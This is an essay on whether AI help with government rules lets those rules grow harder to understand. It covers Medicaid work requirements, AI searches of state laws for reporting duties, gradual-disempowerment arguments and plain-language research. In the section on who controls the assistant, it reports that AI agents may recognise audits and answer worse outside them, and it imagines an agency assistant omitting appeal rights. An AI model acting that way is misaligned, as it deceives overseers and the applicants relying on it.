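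Supporters also wanted the rule because they believe that adults who can work should, and because they wanted to cut spending. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of laws for Congress, expected the requirements to save $326 billion over ten years and to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured in 2034, according to KFF (2025). Much of the saving comes from people leaving the program. If AI got every eligible person through the paperwork, the government would save less, and Congress might look for the money somewhere else.

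Oz's promise may still have made the rule easier to defend, because a legislator who was uneasy about Arkansas could tell voters that things would be different this time. Nothing in the public record shows that the promise changed a vote, but the record does show that officials can use the promise of help as an argument before the help works.

The pressure that worked came from the states, which have to run the checks. Several warned that they wouldn't be ready. Pradhan and Liss report that the June 2026 federal regulations had forced states to scrap months of preparation. In November the administration offered states an optional grace period through June 30, 2027. It is meant for testing and improving their systems, according to Landi (2026) in *Trump administration delays enforcement of Medicaid work requirements for six months*.

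About a dozen states had said by late November that they would use the extra time, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). They still have to check whether people meet the requirement during those months, so the delay postpones the loss of coverage without simplifying the rule.

Food stamps give an early hint of what may follow. The same law extended that program's work requirement to more people, and between June 2025 and August 2026 the number of recipients fell by 14%, from 41.7 million to 35.9 million, faster than forecasters had expected. In Arizona it fell by about half, which state officials blamed on their own struggle to put the new rules in place. Some people left because they no longer qualified, so the drop doesn't measure how many lost food stamps because of the paperwork. But free chatbots were available throughout, and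 they didn't keep everyone enrolled.

### Searching 500 million words of law

The best evidence that AI can shrink the rules comes from Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). The lab built the tool that scanned the laws of all 50 states for reporting requirements, which are a legislature's orders that an agency write a report. *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States* (Ho, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

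These orders are hard to find by hand because they are scattered through thousands of unrelated laws. One section of Maryland's agriculture code, for example, requires a yearly report on how farms produce and use animal manure. A search for the word "report" would return many irrelevant passages and miss requirements that are worded differently. RegLab's tool uses a language model to check each provision of the statutes for a reporting requirement. The researchers then compare the results with state and city government records, and the agencies say which reports they think are worth keeping.

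The checking matters because models can misread statutes. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested five models with search tools on state labor laws. One gave the wrong threshold for a federal model law, and the paper found other mistakes like it. Those models are now well out of date, but a tool that reads 500 million words can make many mistakes even at a low error rate.

*When Government Reports Become the Problem* (Tuohey, 2026) reports that the search found 47,305 reporting requirements. California had fewer than ten in 1940 and about 3,800 by November 2025, roughly five times as many as in 2000. States run by Democrats tend to have more, but the party in power explains only a small part of the difference between states.

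Many of these reports do little good. About 30% of the regular reports that California law requires may never have been filed. In Maryland, a legislator would need between 140 and 558 hours to read every required report, and the high estimate is longer than the 13-week session. One report took 3,500 hours of staff time and cost more than $870,000. Some reports are downloaded five times a year and others tens of thousands of times, regardless of what they cost to produce.

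California's reports multiplied because legislators ask for them after a scandal or as part of a compromise, and somebody else has to write them. Legislators rarely see how much work a report takes, so they have little reason to stop asking. Neither AI nor any other kind of helper caused this. The same problem arises when a legislator's tax credit adds a worksheet to other people's returns, except that here the extra work falls on government employees.

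### What San Francisco repealed

The first big test of the tool was in San Francisco, whose city code and resolutions run to nearly 16 million words. After RegLab's search, the city attorney's office asked each department which of its reports were obsolete, duplicated or unnecessary. In June 2025 it proposed deleting or merging 174 reports, 36% of those that could be amended (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, *City Attorney Introduces Legislation to Modernize Municipal Code with Technology*, 2025).

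Some were easy choices. The director of public works had to report every other year on where newspaper racks could stand, although the city had removed the last ones by 2025. Staff who skipped such a report were technically breaking the law. Other provisions dealt with fines that the library no longer charged.

But the ordinance meant to clean up the code was 362 pages long, and the people voting on it struggled to understand it. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, reports that the board's clerk, who rarely comments on legislation, warned that the ordinance's official summary left out some of the changes. She and a colleague couldn't always work out what a passage would change. Supervisor Myrna Melgar took the ordinance home and "ran it through Claude."

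Claude helped her find changes that deserved a closer look, including one to a requirement to track whether women were paid the same as men. The board postponed the vote for two weeks and in that time restored several reports, including those on sexual harassment, help for small businesses, and the police department's and district attorney's domestic violence figures. It passed the ordinance 7 to 4 in July 2026, Mission Local reports.

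The ordinance also cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Supervisor Jackie Fielder said the yearly audit was crucial to civil liberties. Melgar agreed with the substance of the changes but voted no because she objected to combining so many of them in a single ordinance.

San Francisco's experience partly supports both sides. The city used AI to find obsolete rules that had been in place for years, then repealed them. A supervisor also used AI to examine a bill that its drafters hadn't explained properly, which was good for the public in this case. But if the city had expected every supervisor to use Claude, it would have had less reason to break the ordinance into the smaller pieces its critics wanted.

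### New York, Ohio and Virginia

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's agencies to review their rules, partly with the help of RegLab's data. PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI-Assisted Regulatory Overhaul to Cut Red Tape* (2026) lists lower compliance costs and better public services among the aims. King's *New York trying to purge some outdated regulations* (2026) reports that by the end of October the state was removing rules about the Y2K computer problem and about women in the workforce. Few New Yorkers will probably notice those deletions, but they would notice changes to burdensome fees, which the order also covers.

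Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020, before ChatGPT came out. Schneier on Security cites it as an example of a wholesale revision but does not report how much Ohio removed or whether anyone found the remaining rules easier to follow.

Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin told all state agencies to use Vulcan's AI to look for rules and guidance they could streamline, aiming to cut regulation by a third. McQue reports the target but not how close the state came to it. Even if Virginia reached it, the size of the cut would be weak evidence of how it affected the public.

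The answer depends largely on how a state counts its rules. According to McLaughlin (2026), Virginia and Ohio are among the states that have used counts of regulations as a starting point for reform. His own research found 274,469 "regulatory restrictions" in Texas by counting words and phrases such as "shall" and "must." Such counts can be used to compare states and to track whether the total rises or falls, information most governments lacked before.

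A count like that can also fall without making the rules easier to follow. Suppose a form says, "You must bring a passport. You must bring proof of address. You must bring both within ten days." An official could shorten this to "You must bring a passport and proof of address within ten days." The new sentence is better, and the number of restrictions falls from three to one, but the applicant still needs the same two documents by the same date. If the official instead wrote, "Bring suitable identification promptly," the count would fall to zero, but the applicant would not know what to bring.

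In *Two Key Steps to Get Rid of the Sludge*, Shapiro makes a similar complaint about the Trump administration's order to eliminate ten federal regulations for every new one. If the order worked as intended, it would probably remove many necessary requirements along with the pointless ones. Shapiro would rather the government target particular burdens, using the law that already requires agencies to justify their paperwork.

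### Shorter law and clearer law

Nearly everything governments are known to have removed with AI's help was a burden on officials. If San Francisco's public works department stops reporting to the legislature on newspaper racks, its staff will have more time, but the city's rules will be no easier for residents to read, calculate or predict.

Ho and colleagues would answer that the benefit is indirect, because employees who don't have to spend weeks on a report nobody reads can process permits instead. That is plausible, and faster processing could matter more to someone waiting for a license than a better-written form would. It would be easy to test by comparing waiting times before and after a department is allowed to drop some of its reports, but nobody has yet published such a comparison.

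Removing a report can also make a government harder to understand. Most residents would never read an audit of surveillance cameras, but a reporter or a civil liberties group might, and they would tell everyone else. Lon Fuller thought one such reader in a hundred made publishing laws worthwhile. RegLab's researchers don't claim that reports are bad in general, and they describe the monthly federal jobs report as very important.

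Too many reports can be just as bad for public understanding. In April 2023, San Francisco's planning department overstated evictions in the city by about 1,600, an error of 40%, and nobody caught it before publication. If officials wrote fewer reports, they might check them more carefully, and the public might find the important ones more easily. California is turning some of its paper reports into online dashboards for that reason, and RegLab has written a model law that would end a report after five years unless legislators voted to keep it.

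The same kind of tool could help citizens more directly by listing every document a state requires from people applying for benefits and flagging any the state already has. It could also find parking rules that contradict each other on the same block. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since a model that can identify requirements to write reports can presumably identify requirements to submit documents.

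### Who has to want it

San Francisco's lawyers asked staff in the departments that had to write the city's reports to choose which ones it should drop. The staff knew which reports were a waste of time and stood to gain from the change. In Maryland, four agencies reviewed their lists of reports and recommended removing nearly 20%. Governors in New York and Maryland had political reasons to help, because voters were losing patience with slow government.

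Applicants for benefits know which forms are a waste of time, but city attorneys rarely ask them to go through a list and strike out the ones they don't need. Applicants can complain, but a legislature that added a form to save money may not mind the complaints. Shapiro thinks removing this kind of burden will take a political coalition as well as a better law.

The simplest reform often doesn't need AI. The National Health Law Program (2026), which represents low-income people, advised states to accept an applicant's own statement about a Medicaid exemption where they had no data to check it. It urged them to look for the "simplest and most transparent way" to solve any problem that companies were offering to solve with AI. A state could accept applicants' statements by including one sentence on the form. Federal rules allow this in some cases for the first year, but at least six states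 have chosen to ask for documents instead.

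## Does depending on AI to understand the state weaken citizens' control of it?

A government that ignores complaints about a confusing form still needs the people who complain. They pay most of its taxes, staff its offices and army, and obey most of its laws without anyone watching them. If AI could supply much of the money and labor instead, officials would have less to fear from an unhappy public, whether or not the forms were clear.

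Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call the wider process gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they couldn't run without human work and judgment. Each time AI replaces some of that work or judgment because it is cheaper or better, that reason weakens a little. People could end up with hardly any say even though every step looked sensible. Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, theirs doesn't require a machine that rebels or a sudden leap in ability.

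### A state that needs its people less

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. Political scientists call an oil-funded state a rentier state because its income comes from a resource instead of from taxes on its people. Its rulers don't need a productive, educated population to fund the government, so they have less reason to give people a say. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect.

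Suppose a government gets $70 of every $100 it raises from taxes on people's work. If an unpopular law drives a tenth of workers to emigrate or quit, the government loses $7. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and workers supplied only $10, the same protest would cost it $1. (The figures are invented.)

Oil doesn't always make rulers indifferent to their citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has stayed one. Courts, parties and newspapers can restrain a government that doesn't need its taxpayers much. But people run those institutions too, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will displace people in many parts of society at once.

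Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who sometimes decline to use force. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces would remove this check.

In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) describes the danger of "perfect enforcement". Officials now catch only some of the people who break a rule, but AI could let them find and punish even trivial violations. People have often changed unjust laws partly by breaking them, and Kolt points out that under perfect enforcement, reformers might face penalties before they could challenge the law in court.

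In the legal system, gradual disempowerment comes closest to the worry about unreadable rules. Laws now depend on people to write, interpret and apply them. If AI took over more of this work, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the law could become "not just complex but incomprehensible to humans." Citizens might then be unable to understand the rules or deal with them without AI, whereas the driver at the parking pole could at least puzzle out the signs alone.

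In this argument, rules could become unreadable because machines write and apply them, even if no citizen had ever asked a chatbot for advice. This differs from the crutch argument, in which rules grow because people have help with them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence compared with AI systems but may still live comfortably, perhaps better than they do now. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect even their basic interests, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to "cattle in an industrial farm." Someone who needs AI to claim a pension, but reliably receives it, is far from absolute disempowerment.

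*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts such a change as an existential catastrophe only if people lose meaningful influence over civilization and every realistic way of getting it back. More automation alone wouldn't show that this had happened. But the change might be hard to spot, because formal authority could outlast real influence. Elections could go on as usual while having less and less effect on what the state did.

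### Skill, knowledge and bargaining power

A person who relies on AI to deal with the government could lose three different things, and AI help doesn't threaten them all equally.

| Possible loss | What it would look like | What would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill to deal with rules unaided | Someone can't renew their food stamps when the chatbot is down | They used to know how, or would have learned, and AI meant they didn't have to |
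| The knowledge to judge whether rules are fair | A parent never learns that a raise shrinks their tax credit | AI handles the rule without explaining it |
| The bargaining power that comes from being needed | A government can ignore a strike | AI replaces people's labor, taxes and cooperation |

The crutch argument directly supports the claim that citizens lose skill. It also supports the claim that they lose knowledge, but only if they let AI handle rules without asking about them, since a good explanation would leave them knowing more than before. To show that citizens lose bargaining power, the argument needs a much bigger premise, that AI will replace most of what people do for the state.

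Citizens can also have bargaining power without understanding the state, or understand it without having bargaining power. British coal miners didn't need to understand the tax code to help bring down a government in 1974. A retired tax lawyer may understand all of it and have no more influence than anyone else. If AI made every citizen an expert on the law but took over all their jobs, the optimists would be right that it helps people understand the state, but Kulveit and colleagues could still be right that it weakens people's power over the state.

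### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes the gradual disempowerment paper for treating technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. The paper describes feedback loops in which each loss of influence leads to more losses. Jedlička objects that these loops never run the other way, with people noticing the change, getting angry and stopping it.

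Such anger has many precedents. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organize.

Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely because governments take different approaches. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers and regulating markets, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures.

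This is a fair criticism, but the precedents show only that people resist. The machine breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and they lived when employers still needed workers. Jedlička isn't optimistic either, and expects serious social conflict over AI.

The criticism is also stronger for jobs than for rules. Workers know when they have lost their jobs and usually have someone to blame. It is much harder to organize people against a benefits form that grows by one question a year, especially if an AI assistant fills it in.

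Other critics accept that most people could lose power but expect it to pass to a few other people. Shareholders would still own the AI companies and politicians would still direct the state's systems. Both groups would have good reason to ask their AI how to stay in charge and to follow its advice. If these critics are right, humanity would keep control of AI, but that might not reassure someone who can't understand why the state has cut their benefits.

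A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it without resisting, would solve the problem. This could help whoever has the authority to correct the AI. But if a benefits office's AI obeys the office perfectly, an applicant has no more control over the AI than they had over the office.

Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, yet politicians are nervous about cutting their pensions because so many of them vote. So people can have influence without being useful to the state, as long as officials respect elections. A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could reply that officials respect elections partly because they depend on everyone who isn't retired. That reply is untested, because no country has yet had officials who depend on almost nobody.

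### Do people forget how to cope alone?

Two experiments suggest that people can do well with AI and then struggle without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave some of the nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school access to GPT-4 while they practiced math. Students who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI. On a later exam that everyone took without AI, they scored 17% lower than the students who had never had it.

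Another group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of students without AI, and their exam scores were about the same. The harm therefore depended on how the AI helped.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software tool. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. AI users who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who only had it write the code. But they chose how to use the AI, so the more curious ones might have done better anyway.

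The comparison is imperfect, since neither experiment involved dealing with government. The students and programmers were also supposed to be learning, whereas most people with a tax form just want to finish it. Many also have little skill to lose. Tax software has long done most people's calculations, and the caseworkers in the food stamp experiment got about half the difficult questions wrong without a chatbot.

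The bigger loss may be among people who would otherwise have learned the rules. A teenager with a first summer job might once have found out what a deduction was by working through a simple tax return. A new caseworker might have learned the food stamp rules by looking them up every day for a year. If the caseworker relies on a chatbot and never learns them, clients lose someone who could have caught its mistakes.

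But relying on AI isn't always a loss. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI models, doesn't treat deferring to the AI as a problem in itself. Someone who lets AI fill in a pension form and spends the evening at a council meeting may have gained influence. Its greater concern is teams of people and AI that displace people working alone because the teams are faster, even though the teams' work reflects human values less well. In a benefits office, for instance, caseworkers who approved whatever the AI suggested might get through twice as many files as those who listened to the applicant.

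Researchers could test this directly by giving a random half of new benefit applicants an AI assistant for a year, then asking everyone to complete a renewal without it. They could also ask both groups to explain the main rules, to see whether the assistant had taught people anything.

### What does filling in a tax return teach?

Zelenak, who blamed tax software in an earlier article for hiding the law inside a black box, later defended the tax return in a book, *Learning to Love Form 1040* (2013). According to Soled's *Book Review* in the *Temple Law Review* (2014), Zelenak argues that filling in the main US tax form has civic value.

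Most Americans had no contact with the income tax before the Second World War. It reached about a quarter of the population in 1941, but by 1943 a majority had to file. Radio shows, and later sitcoms, often featured characters agonizing over their returns, cheating on them or facing the tax inspector.

Zelenak thinks the chore of filing a tax return makes people what he calls fiscal citizens. Once a year they see what they earned and what they paid, which reminds them that belonging to a society involves shared sacrifice. They also learn something about how the government raises and spends money, and may vote with more understanding. With a sales tax, people never have to add up what they paid.

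He fears that people who can't follow how their tax is calculated may gradually stop trusting the system and then stop supporting it.

Zelenak still wants filing to be easier. He wants Congress to remove complicated calculations and use fewer tax breaks for social policy, and he wants the government to give people immediate access to the income data it already holds. On this view, filing is valuable because people see their tax bill and understand where it came from. An AI agent that filed a return overnight would destroy most of that value, but one that walked someone through the return might preserve more of it than ordinary tax software does.

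Soled, a tax professor at Rutgers, is more optimistic about technology. People who find filing quick and easy may respect the government more and expect it to be competent at other things, such as building roads. Better software could also let people take charge of their own returns. More than half of taxpayers already relied on someone else in 2011, when paid preparers handled nearly 79 million of the 142 million individual returns.

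Most Direct File users surveyed said the service had increased their trust in the IRS, which slightly supports the point about respect.

The evidence that filing makes people better citizens is weaker. Soled is reassured by a survey in which 87% of people said it was not at all acceptable to cheat on taxes. Yet the IRS estimated that in 2006 people misreported only 1% of their wages, which employers also report, but 56% of income that third parties rarely reported. Both kinds of taxpayer filed returns, so their honesty seems to have depended much more on whether the IRS could check their figures than on any sense of fiscal citizenship.

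Someone could cheat and still have learned a lot about taxes, so those figures don't settle whether filing informs people. A better test would be to ask Americans and taxpayers in countries with pre-filled returns what rate they pay and which tax breaks they get. If the Americans knew no more, filing in its current form would have little civic value for AI to remove.

Soled also suggests that Congress check how easily software could turn each proposed tax rule into simple questions, and avoid rules that can't be converted this way. For example, Congress could replace the vague rules on deducting car expenses with a fixed allowance for each occupation. Unusually for law written to suit machines, this would also be easier for people, though less fair to a plumber who drives more than most. Modern AI handles vague wording far better than the software of 2014 did, so it would put less pressure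 on lawmakers to write such rules.

### Haven't people always relied on experts?

For centuries, people have paid lawyers and accountants to read the law for them, and few would say that hiring an accountant makes someone less of a citizen. For people who could never afford such help, AI is a clear improvement. David, the London tenant who got his rent cut, had more control over his life with a chatbot's help than he would have had alone.

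AI's mistakes may spread differently from a profession's. Kolt expects many legal AI agents to run on a handful of base models, the general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular jobs. An agent that drafts a law could then share biases and blind spots with another that helps judge cases under it, which Kolt calls a "legal monoculture".

Suppose 1,000 taxpayers each have their own accountant, and each accountant has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. About 50 people get the wrong answer. If all 1,000 instead use one AI model with the same error rate, either everybody gets the wrong answer or nobody does. The average number of errors is the same, but two neighbors with different accountants may discover a mistake when they compare answers, while two who use the model will get the same wrong answer and see no reason to question it.

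Shared mistakes are at least easier to correct. Once somebody finds the error, the company can fix it for all 1,000 people in an afternoon, while 50 accountants would each have to learn about it separately.

Accountants are also among Fuller's one in a hundred, who read the law closely enough to criticize it. An AI model doesn't vote or complain to Congress about a confusing rule, even after processing it a million times. If AI replaced most accountants, a legislature could lose some of its best-informed critics, unless AI companies or campaigners collected and published examples of rules the models had trouble interpreting.

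### The scrutable state

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, makes the most developed case that AI could give citizens more control of the state. Caputo, a law scholar at Johns Hopkins, thinks American government has been in a trap since 1887, when Congress created an expert agency to regulate the railroads. Complicated problems need experts, but courts, Congress and the public can't follow the experts' work well enough to control it. While deliberating on a technical pollution case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

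Lawmakers and courts responded by making agencies keep records, give reasons and answer comments. These duties made individual decisions easier to review, but together they made government slower and harder to understand. Changing one number in the US standard for fine particles in the air recently took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and its explanation, which by law should be "concise," was 200 pages long.

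Caputo calls a government "scrutable" if outsiders can understand it. They must be able to see the reasons for a decision and who is responsible for it. This is much the same as legibility in the reversed sense, in which citizens look at the state.

AI could make government easier to scrutinize by explaining technical material in plain terms, identifying the assumptions behind a decision, and letting people question an enormous record without much effort. A group of parents worried about asthma could ask which studies the agency had relied on for its air standard, what it had assumed about children, and which objections it had never answered. No parents' group could have read 700,000 comments before, so the AI wouldn't be replacing a skill they once had. In one small example, San Francisco Supervisor Melgar has already used Claude to find questionable changes in a 362-page ordinance.

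Caputo wants courts, Congress and the public to be able to oversee complex government "without forcing agencies to become simple." That is almost exactly what worries Zelenak, who values simplicity because people can understand a simple tax for themselves. Caputo thinks problems such as climate change and pandemics need complicated expert government, and that citizens can accept complexity if they have good tools for examining it.

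Both could be right about different rules. Power companies and their engineers have to follow an air quality standard. Most citizens only need to know whether it protects them, so they lose little if the standard is complicated and AI helps them examine it. But Medicaid applicants have to follow the rules for proving they work themselves, every few months, with whatever documents they can find. A shorter form would help them much more than being able to question the official record.

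Caputo also says that scrutability is only a precondition for accountability. Someone who learns that a rule is unfair still needs a court that will hear the case, an election that might change something or some other outlet for what Hirschman called voice. Agencies will also be using AI. They reported 3,611 uses in the federal inventory for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Much of what a citizen's AI examines might therefore be the work of another AI.

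### Does understanding through an AI count?

Most people understand vaccines, mortgages and the offside rule because somebody explained them, so knowledge isn't inferior just because it came from a helper. Its value depends on whether the person can use it after the conversation ends.

The couple in Zelenak's example lose $50 of their child tax credit for every extra $1,000 they earn. If their assistant tells them only that their refund is $2,140, they can spend the money but can't tell how a raise would affect the credit. If it explains the phase-out, they can work out that a $4,000 raise would cost them $200 of the credit. They can also ask a candidate whether it is fair that richer couples don't face the same loss on their next raise.

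This works because a phase-out can be explained briefly and accurately. Some laws may not have such an explanation, and an AI's account of them, like official guidance, can then slip into simplexity. Listeners feel that they understand, so they are less likely to ask another question.

Kolt considers a future in which AI outperforms people at most mental work and writes, interprets and enforces much of the law. It could then become harder to understand in several ways:

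- New rules might appear faster than people can learn them, which was Madison's complaint about unstable law.
- AI judges might reason in ways that people can't follow, so nobody could tell from their opinions what the law required.
- A rule might demand something only a machine can do, such as guarding against an enormous number of risks at once.
- Rules that adapt to each case in real time might never exist in a general, public form that anyone could read in advance.

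Lon Fuller would have recognized all four as ways to fail at making law. An assistant could still summarize an AI judge's reasoning in plain language, but people couldn't check the summary's accuracy if no person could follow the original.

These are possibilities, and Kolt doesn't say when they might happen. AI could also apply the law more consistently than human judges do. People have long lived under corporations and governments far more capable than any individual, and the law has controlled them with mixed success. For now, human legislators vote on the laws that AI helps to draft, and they can refuse to pass one they can't understand.

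### Who controls the assistant?

An accountant has a duty to the client, but a chatbot may come from a company with its own interests or from the government whose rules it explains. Kolt warns that AI companies could have their agents enforce some laws and ignore others for business reasons, and that authoritarian governments could use agents to suppress dissent. Influencing an explanation would take a company or government far less effort than either of these. For example, a benefits agency would save money if its assistant never mentioned the right to appeal, and applicants wouldn't notice the omission.

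Dependence makes this worse, because people who can't deal with the state unaided have to accept the terms of the company that provides their assistant. If it raises the price or drops the service, they can't go back to doing the work themselves. Competition offers some protection, since people can switch to another company's chatbot or run a model that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. But switching helps only if they suspect a problem, and the second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake if both run on the same base model.

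AI companies might also gain influence over the law. Kolt points out that AI agents that draft or interpret rules could end up shaping the rules that apply to them. Something similar has already happened on a small scale at Anthropic, which credits several Claude models with helping to write the document it calls a constitution, which it publishes and uses to guide how Claude behaves. Anthropic did this openly and for its own product. If a legislature used a company's model to draft a law on AI, the conflict of interest would be more serious, and voters might not know about it.

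Caputo proposes three changes to the law that would help outsiders check a government's AI. Agencies would keep a file on each system that recorded its purpose, its test results and every version used. If an update effectively changed the rule a system applied, the agency would have to follow the same public process as it would to change the rule itself. Judges would defer to an agency only if it had properly audited its AI, instead of simply trusting its expertise.

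Audits can miss problems, though. Kolt notes that AI agents often recognize when someone is testing them and behave differently, so an assistant could give careful, complete answers to an auditor and worse ones to the public. Researchers can use other AI systems to check for this, but then the public has to trust those systems too.

An easier check for ordinary people is to ask the assistant to quote the rule it relied on, then find that rule on an official website and read it. A restaurant owner who had done this with New York's business chatbot would have learned that employers can't take a cut of workers' tips. But this works only if people can understand the rule. If officials stop writing clearly because everyone has an assistant, people will also find it harder to tell when the assistant is wrong.

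## What could keep rules understandable if few people need to read them?

If AI spares people the trouble that used to make them complain, lawmakers will need another reason to keep rules clear. In 1998, when tax software was spreading fast, Congress tried to give itself one by ordering officials to warn it about complicated tax law.

### Warning Congress about complexity

In the IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998, Congress sought warnings about tax complexity from several sources. It said the committees that write tax bills should hear from front-line IRS experts. It required the IRS to report every year on what made the tax law complicated and how to simplify it. It also required the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, who advise both houses of Congress, to write a "tax complexity analysis" of any bill with a provision that would widely affect individuals or small businesses.

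Zelenak thinks all this did little or no good. The first IRS report, in 2000, discussed three sources of complexity, including the alternative minimum tax. A year later Congress passed tax cuts that pushed millions more people into it. The Joint Committee's staff had warned that the cuts would cause the minimum tax to affect 18 million more returns by 2010.

Blank and Osofsky (2022), in *Simplicity Lost*, describe the early years more favorably. They found a second IRS report, from 2002, though Zelenak believed the IRS never filed one. The National Taxpayer Advocate, the official watchdog for taxpayers, credited the two reports with prompting Congress to adopt many of their main recommendations. The IRS also drew up a questionnaire for scoring the burden of new laws, with questions such as whether people would need a worksheet to find out if they qualified for a credit. The reports stopped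 after 2002. The IRS argued that it was serving the same purpose in other ways, such as sending officials to testify.

The analyses of individual bills continued, but some were nearly useless. In June 2004 the Joint Committee's staff decided that a large tax bill contained nothing that would apply widely, and the House passed it the next day. When the staff did analyze the bill that October, they estimated that one deduction would affect "more than 10 percent" of small businesses, which could mean anything from just over a tenth to all of them. In 2017 they predicted that a new deduction for business income would require no extra records from individuals and no regulations, but the government soon had to issue many regulations to explain it.

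Blank and Osofsky mostly blame Congress, which provided too little money for the work, did nothing when the reports stopped, and often got the analyses too late to change a bill. They suggest that the IRS write its own report on each complicated bill while legislators can still amend it. That would help when warnings are vague or late, but the 2001 warning about the minimum tax was specific, and Congress received it before passing the law. A better report would make little difference to legislators who expected no consequences for ignoring it.

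### A tax return you could do by hand

Zelenak wants Congress to adopt an informal presumption against rules that apply to many people and need heavy calculation. In Zelenak's view, anyone with ordinary finances, basic arithmetic and a calculator should be able to complete their own return easily with pencil and paper. Zelenak doesn't expect people to go back to doing so, but argues that they can understand how a tax works if they could calculate it by hand.

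This standard would be easy to check, but most new rules would pass it if Congress looked at them one at a time. A single 67-year-old with an income of $90,000 is $15,000 over the limit for the full 2025 deduction for older people. The deduction shrinks by six cents for each dollar over the limit, so they lose $900 of the $6,000 and keep $5,100. Working that out takes less than a minute with a calculator. If they also earn tips and overtime and are paying off a new car, they may have three more deductions to check, each with its own income limit. Congress would have to apply the presumption to the whole return, including rules that earlier Congresses passed.

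Congress would also have to hold itself to the presumption. Zelenak admits this would take a change of "hearts and minds," and expects some minds to be harder to change than others. Congress already knew the minimum tax was bad policy and lacked only the nerve to fix it. But most legislators sincerely believe phase-outs are a sensible way to direct help to families with modest incomes, so someone would first have to persuade them otherwise.

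### Writing the law in plainer words

Rewriting a badly worded rule should meet less resistance than changing its substance, because nobody has to give up a tax break or a policy. But it would help much only if the wording is what confuses people. Some legal theorists have argued that legal language has to be complicated because it expresses complicated ideas precisely.

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested this on contracts. They compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspapers, film scripts, academic papers and other writing to find what was unusual about legal prose, according to MIT News' *Objection*. They then gave people without legal training either legal text or a version that changed some of those features but kept the meaning.

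Definitions in the middle of a sentence made the text hardest to read. An invented example is "A tenant, which in this section means anyone who pays rent to live in a property, including a lodger, may appeal within 28 days." The reader has to keep the tenant in mind through the whole definition before learning what a tenant can do. The rule is easier to read as "A tenant may appeal within 28 days," followed by a separate sentence that defines "tenant." Rare words such as "lessee" also made the text harder to read. The passive voice and odd capital letters did not, although plain-language guides often warn against them.

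People without legal training recalled about 38% of the legal versions and 45% to 50% of the plain ones, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*. The ideas were the same in both, so the plainer wording helped. But readers still forgot at least half of the plain versions, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that was due to the difficulty of the ideas. It also measured memory, whereas someone with a contract can reread it.

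In 2023 the same researchers repeated the test with 105 US attorneys, according to *Scientific American*. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the legal versions and more than half of the plain ones. A separate group of lawyers rated the plain versions as better written and just as enforceable.

Ken Adams, a specialist in writing contracts, thinks this makes reform look too easy. He argues in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (Adams on Contract Drafting) that the legal versions were exaggerated. One contained "scienter," a term for guilty knowledge, which he found in only 13 contracts in 60 days of US company filings, compared with 3,742 for "negligence." He adds that the plain versions were meant to have the same legal effect, so asking whether they were equally enforceable revealed little. The extract he saw also avoided standard phrases that lawyers fight over in court, such as "indemnify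 and hold harmless," which are the ones lawyers would be most reluctant to give up.

American governments have been trying to make official language plainer since at least the 1970s. The legal scholar Michael Blasie counted 778 plain-language laws across the United States, according to *Blasie on Plain Language Laws* on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog. Hardly anyone had tracked or studied these laws, so it isn't clear what they achieved.

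Instructions to write plainly may fail because people think a law ought to sound like one. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martinez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) asked 200 people without special training to write either laws against crimes such as arson or stories about someone committing them. In a second experiment, 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of one for foreign visitors. In the laws, 54.6% of sentences had one clause in the middle of another, compared with 25.7% in the tour guide descriptions, according to Adams on Contract Drafting's *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*.

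Martinez and colleagues compare this to the rhymes people use when they make up magic spells, where the strange style signals that the words have power. Adams objects that a law has to be more exact than a story or a description, which could explain the difference instead. The participants also weren't professional drafters. Either way, drafters told to "write clearly" may slip back into legal style without noticing, and telling them to move definitions out of sentences would probably work better.

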